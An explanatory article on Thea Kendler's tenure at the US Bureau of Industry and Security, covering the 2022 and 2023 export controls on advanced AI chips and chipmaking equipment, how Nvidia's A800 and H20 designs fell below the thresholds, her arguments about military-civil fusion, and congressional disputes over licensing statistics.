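# Thea Kendler on export controls for advanced AI chips

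## Kendler's office and the chip rules of 2022 and 2023

Export controls are government rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may go abroad, and to whom. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, and licenses their export. On October 7, 2022, BIS restricted China's access to the most advanced computer chips, which companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to the equipment for making such chips. A year later it closed some of the gaps that chip companies had found in the rules. Thea D. Rozman Kendler ran the office that wrote both sets of rules and handled license applications under them. She defended the rules before Congress and in speeches, mainly by arguing that China's military would use the chips.

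Kendler is a national security lawyer who started in private practice, then spent nearly ten years in the BIS Chief Counsel's office and seven as a prosecutor in the Justice Department's National Security Division, according to Mayer Brown's *Former Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration, Thea Kendler* (2025). In her first speech in office, *Opening Remarks by Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration Thea Kendler* (2022), she said she had been on the team that charged Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, with operating as a criminal enterprise, stealing trade secrets and defrauding banks. She had also worked on the indictment of a Russian accused of setting up a company in Bulgaria to obtain radiation-hardened chips that a US firm could not legally ship to Russia. She was Assistant Secretary of Commerce for Export Administration from 2022 to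 January 2025, and in April 2025 she joined the law firm Mayer Brown as a partner and co-head of its export controls practice.

Under Secretary Alan Estevez headed BIS in those years, and two assistant secretaries ran its main arms. Kendler led Export Administration, which identifies sensitive technologies, writes the rules and reviews license applications. Matthew Axelrod led Export Enforcement, which investigates smuggling and other violations. This split matters for judging Kendler's record, because a limit set too high or a license for a dangerous sale would have gone through her office, while catching smugglers was Axelrod's job. Their work overlapped, though, because how easily a smuggler can evade a rule depends partly on how her staff wrote it.

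### What needs a license, and who decides

Whether an export to China needs a license can depend on the item, the buyer or the use. Kendler set out the categories in her *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023) to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee. BIS required a license for all military and spacecraft items under its jurisdiction, and for every dual-use item that groups of countries have agreed to control together. It also required one for many ordinary commercial items if they were going to a military user in China. Any item under BIS jurisdiction needed a license if the exporter knew it was for certain weapons programs or for military intelligence, or if the recipient was on the Entity List.

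The exporter applies to BIS, and officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State Departments review the application. They consider the technology, the country, everyone involved in the deal, the stated use and, above all, the risk that the item will end up with somebody else. They can approve the application, deny it or return it without action, leaving it undecided. For some exports, the regulations set a "presumption of denial", which means that officials refuse unless there is a strong reason to approve.

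The Entity List names foreign parties that BIS and its partner agencies believe are acting, or may act, against US security or foreign policy interests. A committee of the same four departments, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, adds parties by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote, so any one department can keep a company on the list. Kendler told the subcommittee that by December 2023 the list held more than 700 Chinese parties, over 300 of them added under President Biden.

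These tools would do little against a chip made in Taiwan and shipped to China, since it never passes through the United States. BIS can control such chips through the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies to a foreign-made item if the maker used specified US technology or software, or made the item in a plant whose major equipment is a product of such technology, and if the seller knows that the item is going to a restricted place, user or purpose. BIS had already used the rule against Huawei. In 2020 it expanded the rule to cover any firm that made chips for Huawei with US technology, software or equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025).

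### The letters to Nvidia and AMD

The chip restrictions of 2022 began with private letters. Mayer Brown's *Recent Actions by Commerce Department Reiterates Increased Enforcement of Export Restrictions* (2022), written before the firm hired Kendler, reported that the government had told the chip designer Nvidia on August 26 that it needed a license, effective immediately, to sell certain AI chips to China. Its competitor AMD also got a letter. The companies said publicly that the restrictions affected Nvidia's A100 and H100 and AMD's MI250 and MI250X. Nvidia made its disclosure in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator.

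Officials call these "is informed" letters because they inform a company that a particular export requires a license. They are quick because they skip the long process of writing a regulation, but they bind only the companies that receive them, as TechCentral explained when it reported the plan to turn them into general rules. Computer manufacturers who built servers around the same chips had received no letters, and one of them, or someone asking on their behalf, raised this at a public briefing on October 13. Kendler would not say whether BIS had sent any letters, but she confirmed in the *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022) that manufacturers could ship the finished computers to China without a license until October 21, eight weeks after the letter to Nvidia had required one for the chips.

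### The October 2022 rule

The general rule came out on October 7, 2022, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It was an interim final rule, meaning that it took effect before the public had commented. In her December 2023 testimony Kendler divided it into six parts, to which the rule text and her October briefing add the numbers:

1. BIS required a license to send China chips above certain limits of computing power and link speed, or computers containing such chips. A new foreign direct product rule extended this to chips made abroad.
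2. It required a license for chips and other items bound for Chinese supercomputers, with another foreign direct product rule to match. A supercomputer here means a system able to perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second (or 200 quadrillion at 32 bits) within 41,600 cubic feet.
3. It tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese parties already on the Entity List, so that they could no longer freely buy foreign-made chips produced with US technology. They included seven national supercomputing centers, the National University of Defense Technology and the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii.
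4. It controlled exports to all of China of certain tools essential for making high-end chips. Kendler said at the briefing that only US companies made these tools.
5. It required a license for any item under US jurisdiction going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the computing, the line was 16 or 14 nanometers and below, for chips with non-planar transistors. For memory it was 18 nanometers or less (DRAM) or 128 layers or more (NAND flash). US citizens, residents and companies also needed a license to support such factories, even with goods that contained nothing American.
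6. It controlled items that Chinese firms would use to develop or build chipmaking equipment of their own.

BIS reviewed most license applications under the rule with a presumption of denial. The main exception was for factories in China owned by companies headquartered in the United States or an allied country, and BIS reviewed those applications case by case. It expected the chip provisions to add about 1,600 license applications a year.

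The rule went further than the Entity List. In her *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2022), given to a technical advisory committee on November 2, Kendler said that above the thresholds it applied to everyone in China, whether or not they were on the list. She attributed this to military-civil fusion, China's policy of joining civilian and military technology development.

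### How the A800 got through

For chips, BIS used two measures in 2022, and a chip had to reach both limits before the control applied. The first measure was computing power:

*processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length of each operation*

The limit was 4,800. A chip reaches it with 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Where a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest result counts. The second measure was the total rate at which the chip can exchange data with other chips, leaving out ordinary working memory:

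*link speed = data in and out per second, added up over all connections*

The limit on link speed was 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). Link speed matters because developers train large AI models on many chips at once, and the chips have to keep passing results to one another.

Nvidia's A100 reached both limits. Its data sheet lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, and 312 × 16 = 4,992, about 4% over the limit. The 8-bit figure gives the same result (624 × 8 = 4,992). The data sheet also lists figures twice as high for calculations in which the chip can skip zeros, but BIS told exporters to ignore those. Nvidia's own chip-to-chip connection ran at exactly 600 GB/s, and the control began at "600 or more". A standard connection to the rest of the computer added another 64 GB/s.

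The A100 was so close to the link limit that Nvidia could easily make a version below it. According to the Congressional Research Service, Nvidia brought out the A800 for Chinese customers, with the chip-to-chip connection cut from 600 to 400 GB/s. The A800 kept the A100's computing power and still scored 4,992, but the control on advanced chips did not apply because the connection was now below the limit. Nvidia did the same with the newer H100, whose Chinese version it called the H800. Sales of both chips complied with the rule. Chinese developers could therefore buy chips with all of the A100's computing power but slower communication between them.

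### The October 2023 rules

On October 17, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a revised chip rule, a separate revised rule on chipmaking equipment and a set of Entity List additions. The two rules mostly took effect on November 17. The chip rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), also answered comments on the 2022 version. One commenter wrote that only a small group of experts could fully understand the rule, and another wrote that BIS had not seemed ready to advise the public on it. BIS disagreed with the first comment but simplified the calculations. Other commenters wanted more time to prepare, and BIS replied that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment and parts.

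The most important change was to drop the link test, as the National Law Review noted at the time. That alone caught the A800, because 4,992 was still above 4,800. BIS kept the computing measure under the name total processing performance and added a new one:

*performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimeters*

Density is meant to catch small chips that a buyer could combine. Suppose a designer splits a chip with a score of 4,992 and an area of 800 square millimeters into three equal pieces. Each piece scores only 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density is still 6.24 because area and performance shrank in proportion.

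For chips designed or marketed for data centers, BIS combined the measures into two levels. Exporters needed a license for the upper level, which covered every chip scoring 4,800 or more, and chips scoring 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)* lists the lower level as a score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of 1.6 to 5.92, or a score of at least 1,600 with a density of 3.2 to 5.92. Chiao describes the lower-level chips as banned from China, which is a little too strong, because exporters could use a new exception called "notified advanced computing". The seller had to notify the government in advance, and the agencies then decided whether to require a license application. The rule covered chips for other uses, such as gaming, only if they scored 4,800 or more, and exporters could use the exception for those chips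 too.

Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20. It performs 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, according to seller listings reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*. Its score is therefore 148 × 16 = 2,368, just below the 2,400 line. Below that line, the rules still covered chips with a density of 3.2 or more, but TweakTown's *NVIDIA's tweaked H20 AI GPU enters mass production in Q2 2024* (2024) put the H20's density at 2.9. The H20 therefore needed neither a license nor a notification under the chip limits.

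| Chip | Processing performance | Chip-to-chip link | October 2022 limits | October 2023 limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Reached both | Above |
| A800 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | Below the link limit | Above |
| H20 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | 900 GB/s | Below the performance limit | Below |

The H20's link speed, which Chiao gives as 900 GB/s, is 1.5 times the A100's. With the link test gone, Nvidia could make the links as fast as it liked. It also gave the chip a lot of fast memory, which neither rule measured. Memory speed matters a lot when a trained model is answering users, and SemiAnalysis calculated in *Nvidia's New China AI Chips* that one of Nvidia's new chips for China was over 20% faster than the H100 at that work. The H20 remained the best chip US firms could sell in China until President Trump approved sales of the H200, according to the Council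 on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*.

Kendler explained the other changes at a public briefing on November 6, 2023. The trade newsletter WTTL published an edited text. The 2022 rule had depended on where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could try to buy through a branch in another country. The 2023 rule required a license, wherever the chips were going, for any buyer that had its headquarters or its ultimate parent's headquarters in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. BIS also extended the chip controls to dozens of other countries to make diversion harder. It generally presumed approval for exports to those countries, unless the buyer or its parent had its headquarters in an embargoed place.

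BIS gave foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, a list of warning signs to help them recognize a restricted Chinese design. It also added two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all, to the Entity List, so that foundries needed a license to supply them.

The equipment rule covered more types of machine, including tools for lithography (printing circuit patterns onto silicon), etching, cleaning and inspection. It applied to all countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau. However, Americans working for companies from the United States or partner countries no longer needed licenses for their part in the work, unless an owner from an embargoed country held a majority stake.

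Kendler told Congress that the revisions were adjustments and that the policy had not changed. In her briefing, she was more open about what the new limits could not do. She said that BIS controlled the capabilities of individual chips, but a buyer could reach the same capabilities by networking many of them. She asked industry for technical ways to cap the number of chips in a network. BIS had just dropped its only direct limit on how fast chips could exchange data. She also asked for comments on rules for cloud computing, which lets developers use chips without importing them.

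Her main appearances on the controls, apart from the two public briefings, were:

- November 2, 2022: Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee
- May 2023: Congress
- July 2023: Congress
- November 2023: Stanford
- December 12, 2023: House Foreign Affairs Subcommittee on Oversight and Accountability
- January 2024: Congress
- March 2024: BIS conference
- July 2024: Congress

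## Her case: military use, narrow limits and acting before allies

Kendler made much the same argument for the controls throughout her time in office, often in the same words. The fullest version is the statement that Kendler gave to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in January 2024. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Advanced chips make supercomputing possible, and supercomputing makes advanced AI possible.
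2. AI can make a military's decisions, planning and logistics faster and more accurate. It is also useful for radar, jamming, signals intelligence (intercepting communications) and "cognitive" electronic warfare, in which a system adapts to enemy signals. Combined with facial recognition, it helps governments watch their own people.
3. China wants a "world class" military and is going to great lengths to get the technology for one. Under military-civil fusion, its government deliberately blurs the line between civilian companies and the defense industry, and it can force companies to help.
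4. US officials therefore cannot rely on a civilian buyer in China to stay civilian, so the limits have to cover the whole country.

The military uses Kendler named changed a little over time. In November 2022 she stressed the processing of huge amounts of data, which she said would help the People's Liberation Army plan operations and project power abroad. By July 2024 she also named the development of advanced weapons and malicious cyber activity. She mentioned repression throughout. At a Senate hearing that month, she said facial recognition might be appropriate in an airport but not for surveilling minorities in Xinjiang or Tibet.

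In these statements, she never raises the possibility that people could lose control of AI systems. She came closest in *Remarks of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (2023), a speech at Stanford University on November 9, where she called for a global consensus on the safe use of AI and other "value neutral" technologies. She sees the danger in who uses the technology. That is a reason to keep chips from particular countries, but not to slow AI development in the United States, whose technological lead she wanted to protect.

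### Why civilian buyers need a license too

Kendler told the House subcommittee that export controls usually try to stop military uses while allowing civilian ones. This works only if officials can tell the two apart, and she gave two reasons why they cannot in China. First, Chinese policy aims to make new technology serve both the economy and the military. Second, a firm that does not want to work with the military has little choice if the government demands its help. A buyer could therefore be honest in a license application and still end up handing over the technology. The second reason seems stronger because it does not depend on what the buyer intends.

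Kendler accepted that the controls would therefore "target predominantly commercial items". Kevin Wolf, who held her post under President Obama, described how this differed from traditional controls in testimony to Congress in May 2023, published by CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. Traditional controls did not single out countries and mostly covered items with a fairly direct connection to weapons. The new ones responded to threats from particular countries and could apply even to basic commercial goods and foreign-made goods.

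Kendler's public argument relies more on reasoning about what China's government wants and what it can compel than on evidence that chips were passed to the military. Her prepared statements to Congress of May 2023, December 2023 and January 2024 give no example of a civilian company in China doing this with AI chips. The closest case is Cambricon, a Chinese AI chip start-up that BIS put on the Entity List in December 2022 for supporting military modernization, but Cambricon designs its own chips. There may be better evidence that she could not publish. At a BIS conference in March 2024, Kendler (2024) said that her licensing officers had worked with the intelligence agencies to understand the threat before the rule was written.

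### The "scalpel" and the charge of economic containment

Kendler insisted that the controls were narrow. At Stanford, she said the goal was to use a "scalpel approach" against China's military modernization, and that the United States did not want to decouple from China or hinder its economic development. She also cited the "small yard, high fence" policy of Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security advisor, which meant strictly protecting a few technologies.

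Some of the details support her. The chip limits left most chips alone. In the guidance that Kendler gave to a technical advisory committee in November 2022, a restricted chip factory meant a single building, so a second building at the same address could escape the controls if it made only older chips. Plants that only packaged or tested chips were outside the definition altogether. (If a building had both advanced and older production lines, however, the controls covered all of it.)

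China's government did not accept that the aim was narrow. Kendler herself reported that it argued, at the United Nations and elsewhere, that the controls were an economic measure to restrain China's growth. Even those who distrust Beijing can see a difficulty with the claim of a narrow aim, because the limits depend on what a chip can do, regardless of how the buyer uses it. The same limit therefore applies to a Chinese hospital group and a Chinese weapons laboratory. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024), from the US Congress's audit office, gives medical diagnosis and the modeling of nuclear explosions as two uses of AI that runs on advanced chips.

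US chip companies also objected, telling BIS that unilateral US controls would put them at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. In December 2024, when BIS was preparing a further rule on AI chips for data centers, the software trade association SIIA expressed "profound concern" to the White House in *Proposed Export Controls on Advanced AI Chips and Compute Framework* (2024).

In reply, Kendler told Congress in December 2023 that BIS had "focused solely" on national security and foreign policy. That addresses the motives for the controls, but much of the objection concerns their effects. She had already conceded a good deal about the effects, saying that the controls hit mainly commercial items and that AI had great civilian value, including in lifesaving medicine. "Scalpel" fairly describes the range of chips covered but not the range of buyers, since the controls apply to everyone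 in China. By her own argument about military-civil fusion, they could not be limited to fewer buyers.

The controls on chipmaking equipment are harder to reconcile with Kendler's statement at Stanford that restraining technological development was not the goal. When asked whether the 2022 limits on items for building such equipment in China also covered foreign toolmakers with plants there, she said the intent was to restrict Chinese domestic companies, although the rule as written applied to foreign ones too. BIS therefore intended to stop a Chinese industry from developing a technology. There is a security case for that, because a China with its own tools could make military chips that Washington has no way to block, but it still meant restraining technological development. A month after the Stanford speech, Kendler cited the difficulties of a Chinese toolmaker and of China's largest chip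 foundry as signs that the controls were having an impact.

She also defined security broadly. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in July 2024, Senator Katie Britt asked her how to cut off China without making American consumers pay for it. Kendler said that national security came before everything else, but that US technological leadership was part of national security (*Advancing National Security Through Export Controls, Investment Security*, the printed hearing record, 2026). If leadership counts as security, then staying ahead of China in a commercially valuable technology is both a security aim and an economic one, and the word "solely" does not mean much. Wolf had warned about this kind of vagueness. In *Kevin Wolf Testimony*, he referred back to his 2021 argument that effective export controls need a coherent statement of the country's current security objectives.

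Other defenders of the controls have been more open about their economic aims. David Feith, a former senior director for technology on the National Security Council, said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026) that the controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and security advantages.

The government has also made at least one control part of its trade diplomacy since Kendler left. BIS suspended a later rule that extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed parties, and in November 2026 it prolonged the suspension until January 10, 2027, according to DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026). By suspending a security rule during a trade truce, the government is treating the rule as something it can bargain with. That makes the Chinese charge more plausible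 than it was when Kendler answered it, although it does not show what BIS intended in 2022, under a different president.

In her favor, BIS published its reasons, its technical limits and its list of restricted companies. When China restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chipmaking, she complained that China had not backed up any security reason and appeared to be retaliating.

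### "Damming half the river"

In May 2023 Kendler told the Senate Banking Committee that export controls "can only be effective when other technology producers implement comparable controls". If other countries sell the same product, buyers go to them, and the country with the controls loses business without gaining security. She compared this to "damming half the river", a phrase she credited to Eric Hirschhorn, a former head of BIS.

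In 2026, the US-China Business Council, which represents US companies, surveyed its members about products held up in license review. According to *America's China Licensing Regime Now Helps Beijing* (2026), 82% of the affected firms said a Chinese or other non-US supplier was ready to take the order. The council's members want faster licensing, so the figure may be somewhat high, and it is not specific to AI chips.

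At Stanford, Kendler repeated the warning about the half-dammed river. She also said the chip rules were "not multilateral", meaning that no standing international group had agreed to them, and that "we could not wait". She had not changed her mind by December 2023, when she told the House the same thing she had said in May, word for word. She added that 45 of the 46 emerging technologies BIS had identified for control under a 2018 law were under multilateral controls. Acting alone was unusual for BIS, and she had to explain why it would work this time.

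For the chips themselves, she explained that the United States did not need anyone else. She said there were rare cases in which it "truly monopolizes" a critical technology. Taiwanese factories make the most advanced chips, but they use US tools and software, so the foreign direct product rule applies to what they make. This answers the river problem well. If a European company designed a chip as powerful as Nvidia's and had it made in Taiwan for Chinese customers, it would need a US license just as Nvidia does, so it could not simply take over the sales Nvidia had lost.

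Equipment was different, because Dutch and Japanese companies make some of the most advanced machines. Kendler said in March 2024 that her engineers had mapped the key technologies China depended on, and that these came from the United States "and its allies". Japan and the Netherlands announced their own controls in March and June 2023. These were probably the "similar controls" she mentioned at Stanford without naming the countries, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS 'Could Not Wait' for Allies to Impose Similar Chip Controls* pointed out. BIS had imposed its first equipment controls alone, in October 2022, but it did not widen them until October 2023, after both countries had acted, which fits her principle fairly well.

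The allies may not have gone as far as Washington wanted, though. At the July 2024 hearing, Senator Chris Van Hollen said he understood that there had been less progress than expected with the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. He asked whether the United States would use the foreign direct product rule to secure cooperation. Kendler talked about the importance of coordination. When he asked again, she called the rule "a heavy measure" and offered to discuss the circumstances later. Her reluctance is understandable, because applying the rule to Dutch machines would have meant overriding an ally, not just acting without waiting for allies, as BIS had with chips made in Taiwan.

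### Russia and the Wassenaar Arrangement

Her other reason for not waiting for allies was that Russia was blocking the usual route, the Wassenaar Arrangement. This international group agrees on controls for conventional arms and most dual-use technology. Its decisions must be unanimous, and Russia is a member. In March 2024 Kendler said Russia had obstructed new Wassenaar controls for two years. This mattered more because some countries' laws allow only controls adopted by Wassenaar or one of three similar groups.

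Wassenaar had not stopped working entirely. Two months earlier, Kendler had told the House that its members had adopted 31 US proposals in three years. But these included removals and editorial changes as well as new controls, and part of those three years came before the invasion of Ukraine. It seems very unlikely that Russia would have agreed to controls aimed at China's military, so waiting for Wassenaar would probably have taken years.

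That explains why there were no multilateral chip controls, but not why there were no plurilateral ones, which selected countries adopt outside the standing groups. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States quickly arranged plurilateral controls with 38 partners, including Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. In January 2024, 15 months after the first chip rule, Kendler was still saying that BIS was working on a similar agreement for advanced chips.

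The most likely reason is that the partners were not yet convinced. They could all see the invasion of Ukraine, but the danger from Chinese AI chips had only been predicted. Kendler said that BIS relied on the intelligence agencies to help persuade allies. "We could not wait" therefore seems to have meant that persuading them would take too long and that the United States could manage without them on chips. At Stanford she did not say what would have happened if BIS had waited another six months or a year.

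### The Samsung and SK Hynix plants

Acting first also meant US rules could harm companies in allied countries. Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two big memory chip makers, have factories in China that need US equipment. In October 2023 BIS updated their status as "validated end-users", which lets particular plants that have passed a US security review receive specified items without individual licenses. At Stanford, Kendler called this critical for the global chip supply chain and part of the effort to prevent unintended side effects.

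The exemption is somewhat inconsistent with her argument about military-civil fusion, since a Korean-owned factory in China also has to deal with the Chinese government. BIS presumably thought that the review and foreign ownership made the risk acceptable. The exemption was also a concession to an ally whose cooperation she wanted.

In August 2025, under President Trump, BIS revoked the status, calling it a "Biden-era loophole" in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole* (2025). Its main complaint was that the status was unfair, because no US-owned factory in China had the same privilege. The companies got 120 days to obtain licenses. BIS said it intended to let them keep their existing plants running but not expand them or upgrade their technology. The government then gave both companies an annual license to bring in equipment during 2026, according to The Standard's *US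 approves Samsung SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026*.

Kendler's assurance to South Korea lasted only as long as the administration that gave it, but Samsung and SK Hynix have kept investing in their Chinese plants. In August, both were increasing their spending on equipment for those plants through 2027, even though access to Western tools was becoming less predictable (Wang, 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*). By November, Washington was holding back approval for American equipment that SK Hynix needed at its plant in Dalian (Wang, 2026, *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan*). The dispute has put pressure on a plan by SK Hynix's US subsidiary to spend about $45 billion on two memory chip factories in Marcy, New York (TechSpot, 2026, *US export restrictions on China threaten SK Hynix's plans*).

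### If US dominance does not last

Kendler's case for acting alone on chips works only if the world's best chip factories continue to need US technology. "We may be dominant today," she said at Stanford, but that did not mean the United States would be dominant tomorrow. She added that areas of US dominance were rarer than some policymakers imagined.

The controls could even help to end it. At the July 2024 hearing, Senators Tim Scott and Britt both cited a study by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York on the cost of the chip controls to US companies. Scott put the loss at $130 billion. Britt said the controls might also be pushing Chinese firms to develop the technology themselves. Kendler did not dispute either point. She said that without multilateral controls "we may fail", and that foreign manufacturers might start designing US components out of their products.

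Replacing US tools and software would be slow and expensive for a Taiwanese factory, which would also have to give up the best equipment available. That gives the United States some time. China has a much stronger reason to replace them, because its companies cannot buy the restricted chips anyway. The foreign direct product rule would not cover a chip made in China with Chinese tools and software, no matter how many allies had signed up.

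## The dispute with Congress over licenses, Huawei and enforcement

US chip companies complained that the controls went too far, while many Republicans in Congress thought BIS still approved too many exports to China. The Republicans raised this complaint with Kendler and her superior, Alan Estevez, at several hearings in 2023. They argued mostly about ordinary licenses, and about Huawei in particular, rather than AI chips. The dispute matters for the chip rules too, because the strictness of a license requirement depends on how officials decide the applications.

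### McCaul's 8 percent

Michael McCaul, the Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave Estevez the best-known figures on February 28, 2023. He said that in the first three months of 2022 BIS had denied 8% of license applications for Chinese companies on the Entity List and approved more than $23 billion worth. He also said that in one six-month period BIS had approved $60 billion in licenses for Huawei and $40 billion for SMIC, China's largest chip foundry (transcript, House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Combating the Generational Challenge of CCP Aggression*, 2023).

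McCaul had a good point even without the percentages. The government had listed these companies because it thought they threatened US interests, and then it approved most of what suppliers asked to sell them. Kendler herself justified the chip rules by arguing that a Chinese company cannot refuse to help the military. If so, almost anything that strengthened Huawei or SMIC was a potential problem, including otherwise harmless goods.

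In December 2023 McCaul followed up with a 61-page report. According to Bloomberg Law's *Republican Slams Lax Enforcement of China Tech Trade Curbs* (2023), it accused BIS of approving sensitive exports too readily, putting US companies' interests first and being reluctant to penalize violators. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) wrote in its report on BIS that licensing officials "cannot see themselves as the voice of business". BIS could reply that Congress itself had made business part of its job. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Six Years of Enhancing Scrutiny & Expanding Controls* (2024) pointed out that since 1969 Congress has required the government to consider whether foreign companies sell the same item before restricting it.

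The 8% figure is correct, but it counts only denials and leaves out applications that BIS returned without action. BIS decided 242 applications in that quarter, according to a Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *US approved 192 licences for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms early 2022* (2023). It approved 192, denied 19 and returned 31 without action. Together, the denied and returned applications made up 50 of the 242, or 21%.

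The dollar figures are harder to interpret. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) explained in its reply, *Information to Accompany House Foreign Affairs Committee document* (2023), that a license generally lasts four years, that exporters estimate the value in advance and that many never use the full amount. The $23 billion was therefore roughly what suppliers hoped to sell over four years, not what they had shipped in three months. Sometimes the listed company was only an intermediary for the goods. McCaul's figure for Huawei also seems to cover part of an earlier administration. The newspaper gives almost the same amount, $61 billion, for November 2020 to April 2021, a period that began under President Trump and ended before Kendler took office.

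BIS was less convincing about what it had approved. It said the licenses were "primarily" for items too ordinary to be on its control list and others that posed no significant security concern. But 115 of the 192 approvals, or 60%, contained controlled technology. Some controlled items are much more sensitive than others, so BIS may have been right that these posed little risk. The public could not check, because the committee released the totals without describing the items.

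Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, said the totals gave no information about the transactions and that it was "disingenuous" to infer from them that BIS was approving dangerous sales. His objection is fair, but the totals also don't show that the sales were safe.

### What Kendler counted

Kendler answered with figures for the whole of China. In May 2023 she told the Senate Banking Committee that BIS and the other departments had reviewed 5,064 applications in 2022 and denied or returned about 26% of them. For 2023, she reported 4,494 applications, with about 30% denied or returned. Her figures suggest much stricter licensing than McCaul's, mainly because she included returned applications and he did not.

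| Source and period | Applications counted | Denied | Denied or returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCaul, January to March 2022 | 242, listed Chinese companies | 8% | 21% |
| Kendler, 2022 | 5,064, all of China | Not given | About 26% |
| Kendler, 2023 | 4,494, all of China | Not given | About 30% |
| BIS, 2018 to 2023 | 3,934, listed Chinese companies | Not given | 33%, including revoked licenses |

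It is unclear whether a returned application should count as a refusal. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *BIS Licensing Data Report Breakdown for PRC Companies on the Entity List* (2023) lists the possible reasons for a return. The applicant may have asked for the application back, failed to send documents or stopped answering questions. BIS also returns an application when the item is outside its jurisdiction or an exception applies, and in those cases the exporter may not need a BIS license. The refusal rate in McCaul's quarter was therefore between 8% and 21%.

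Counting returned applications makes a similar difference over a longer period. CSET calculated in a guide to BIS data that the average approval rate for exports to China from 2018 to 2022 was 92% without returned applications and about 20 percentage points lower with them. This is how one side could say that BIS approved nearly all applications while the other said it turned back more than a quarter.

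The table also shows that in early 2022 BIS turned back a smaller share of applications for blacklisted companies (21%) than for China as a whole that year (26%). BIS explained that suppliers to a listed company need licenses even for ordinary goods that they could sell to other Chinese buyers without one. That probably accounts for much of the difference.

BIS looks far stricter when its decisions are measured by value rather than by number. From 2018 to 2023 it approved 2,641 applications involving listed Chinese companies, worth about $335 billion, and denied, revoked or returned 1,293, worth $545 billion. Those it did not approve made up 33% of the applications but 62% of the value. The values are inflated, however, because the foreign direct product rule for Huawei covered so many foreign-made goods. A US company needed a license if it knew that a foreign customer would use its test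 equipment to make parts for Huawei products, even though the equipment would never go to Huawei.

All these figures cover goods of every kind, not just AI chips. BIS said the approved Huawei applications covered items such as exercise equipment, office furniture and touchscreen sensors for tablets. For Sichuan University, which is also on the list, BIS approved components for treating tumors and infectious diseases. McCaul's figures cover a quarter that ended months before the government first restricted AI chips. Kendler's 2023 figures include applications under the chip rules, but she did not say how many or how BIS decided them.

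### Do companies avoid applying?

Kendler repeatedly said that refusal rates understate how strict BIS is, because US companies generally do not apply for licenses they expect BIS to refuse. Meeks made the same argument. CSET agreed that companies have little reason to go through a long and expensive process if they expect to fail, and pointed out that the State Department, which licenses military exports, denied only 0.7% of applications in fiscal 2021.

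As evidence, Kendler said that applications for China fell by 26.2% from 2021 to 2022, and by another 10.7% the next year. The second drop supports her point fairly well. BIS had expected the October 2022 chip provisions to bring in about 1,600 more applications a year, but the total for China fell by 570 in 2023. Companies facing a presumption of denial may well have decided not to apply.

The first drop is weaker evidence because most of 2022 had passed before the October rule came out. Much of the decline may have come from fewer applications involving Huawei and SMIC. Applications involving listed Chinese companies peaked at 1,751 in 2021, after BIS had added those two to the list. By 2023 they made up 16% of the China total, or about 720. That decrease of roughly 1,000 would explain around 40% of the whole decline since 2021. Some suppliers may have given up after a refusal, as Kendler's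 argument suggests, but others still had valid licenses and did not need new ones.

Companies also sought licenses for a lot of trade that BIS would not approve. In 2021 alone, BIS denied, revoked or returned $337 billion of the nearly $560 billion in applications involving listed Chinese companies. Kendler's argument is probably right where BIS presumes denial. It is weaker for sales to companies like Huawei, because BIS decided many of those applications case by case and suppliers had a lot to gain by applying.

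If Kendler is right that companies screen themselves, we cannot learn much from her own percentages either. The share of applications that BIS turned back rose from 26% to 30%, which could mean that officials became stricter or that companies became worse at guessing which applications would be approved. BIS turned back about the same number in both years (roughly 1,320 and 1,350), and the percentage rose because approvals fell from about 3,750 to 3,150.

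She also presented slow reviews as evidence of care. Applications for China took an average of 76 days in 2021, 90 in 2022 and 92 in 2023, while the average for other countries was 43 days in 2022 and 31 in 2023. But in her July 2024 statement, she listed longer reviews among the reasons BIS needed more money. Hard cases and a small staff could both have lengthened the reviews, but the averages don't show how much each contributed.

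### Hagerty, Gallagher and the Huawei licenses

Huawei had been on the Entity List since 2019, but this did not ban all sales to the company. Estevez told McCaul that the previous administration's licensing policy still applied and was under assessment. The policy allowed sales of items "below 5G" (the fifth generation of mobile networks) and below the level used in cloud computing. BIS often pointed out that it had inherited the policy, but by then President Biden had been in office for two years and could have changed it.

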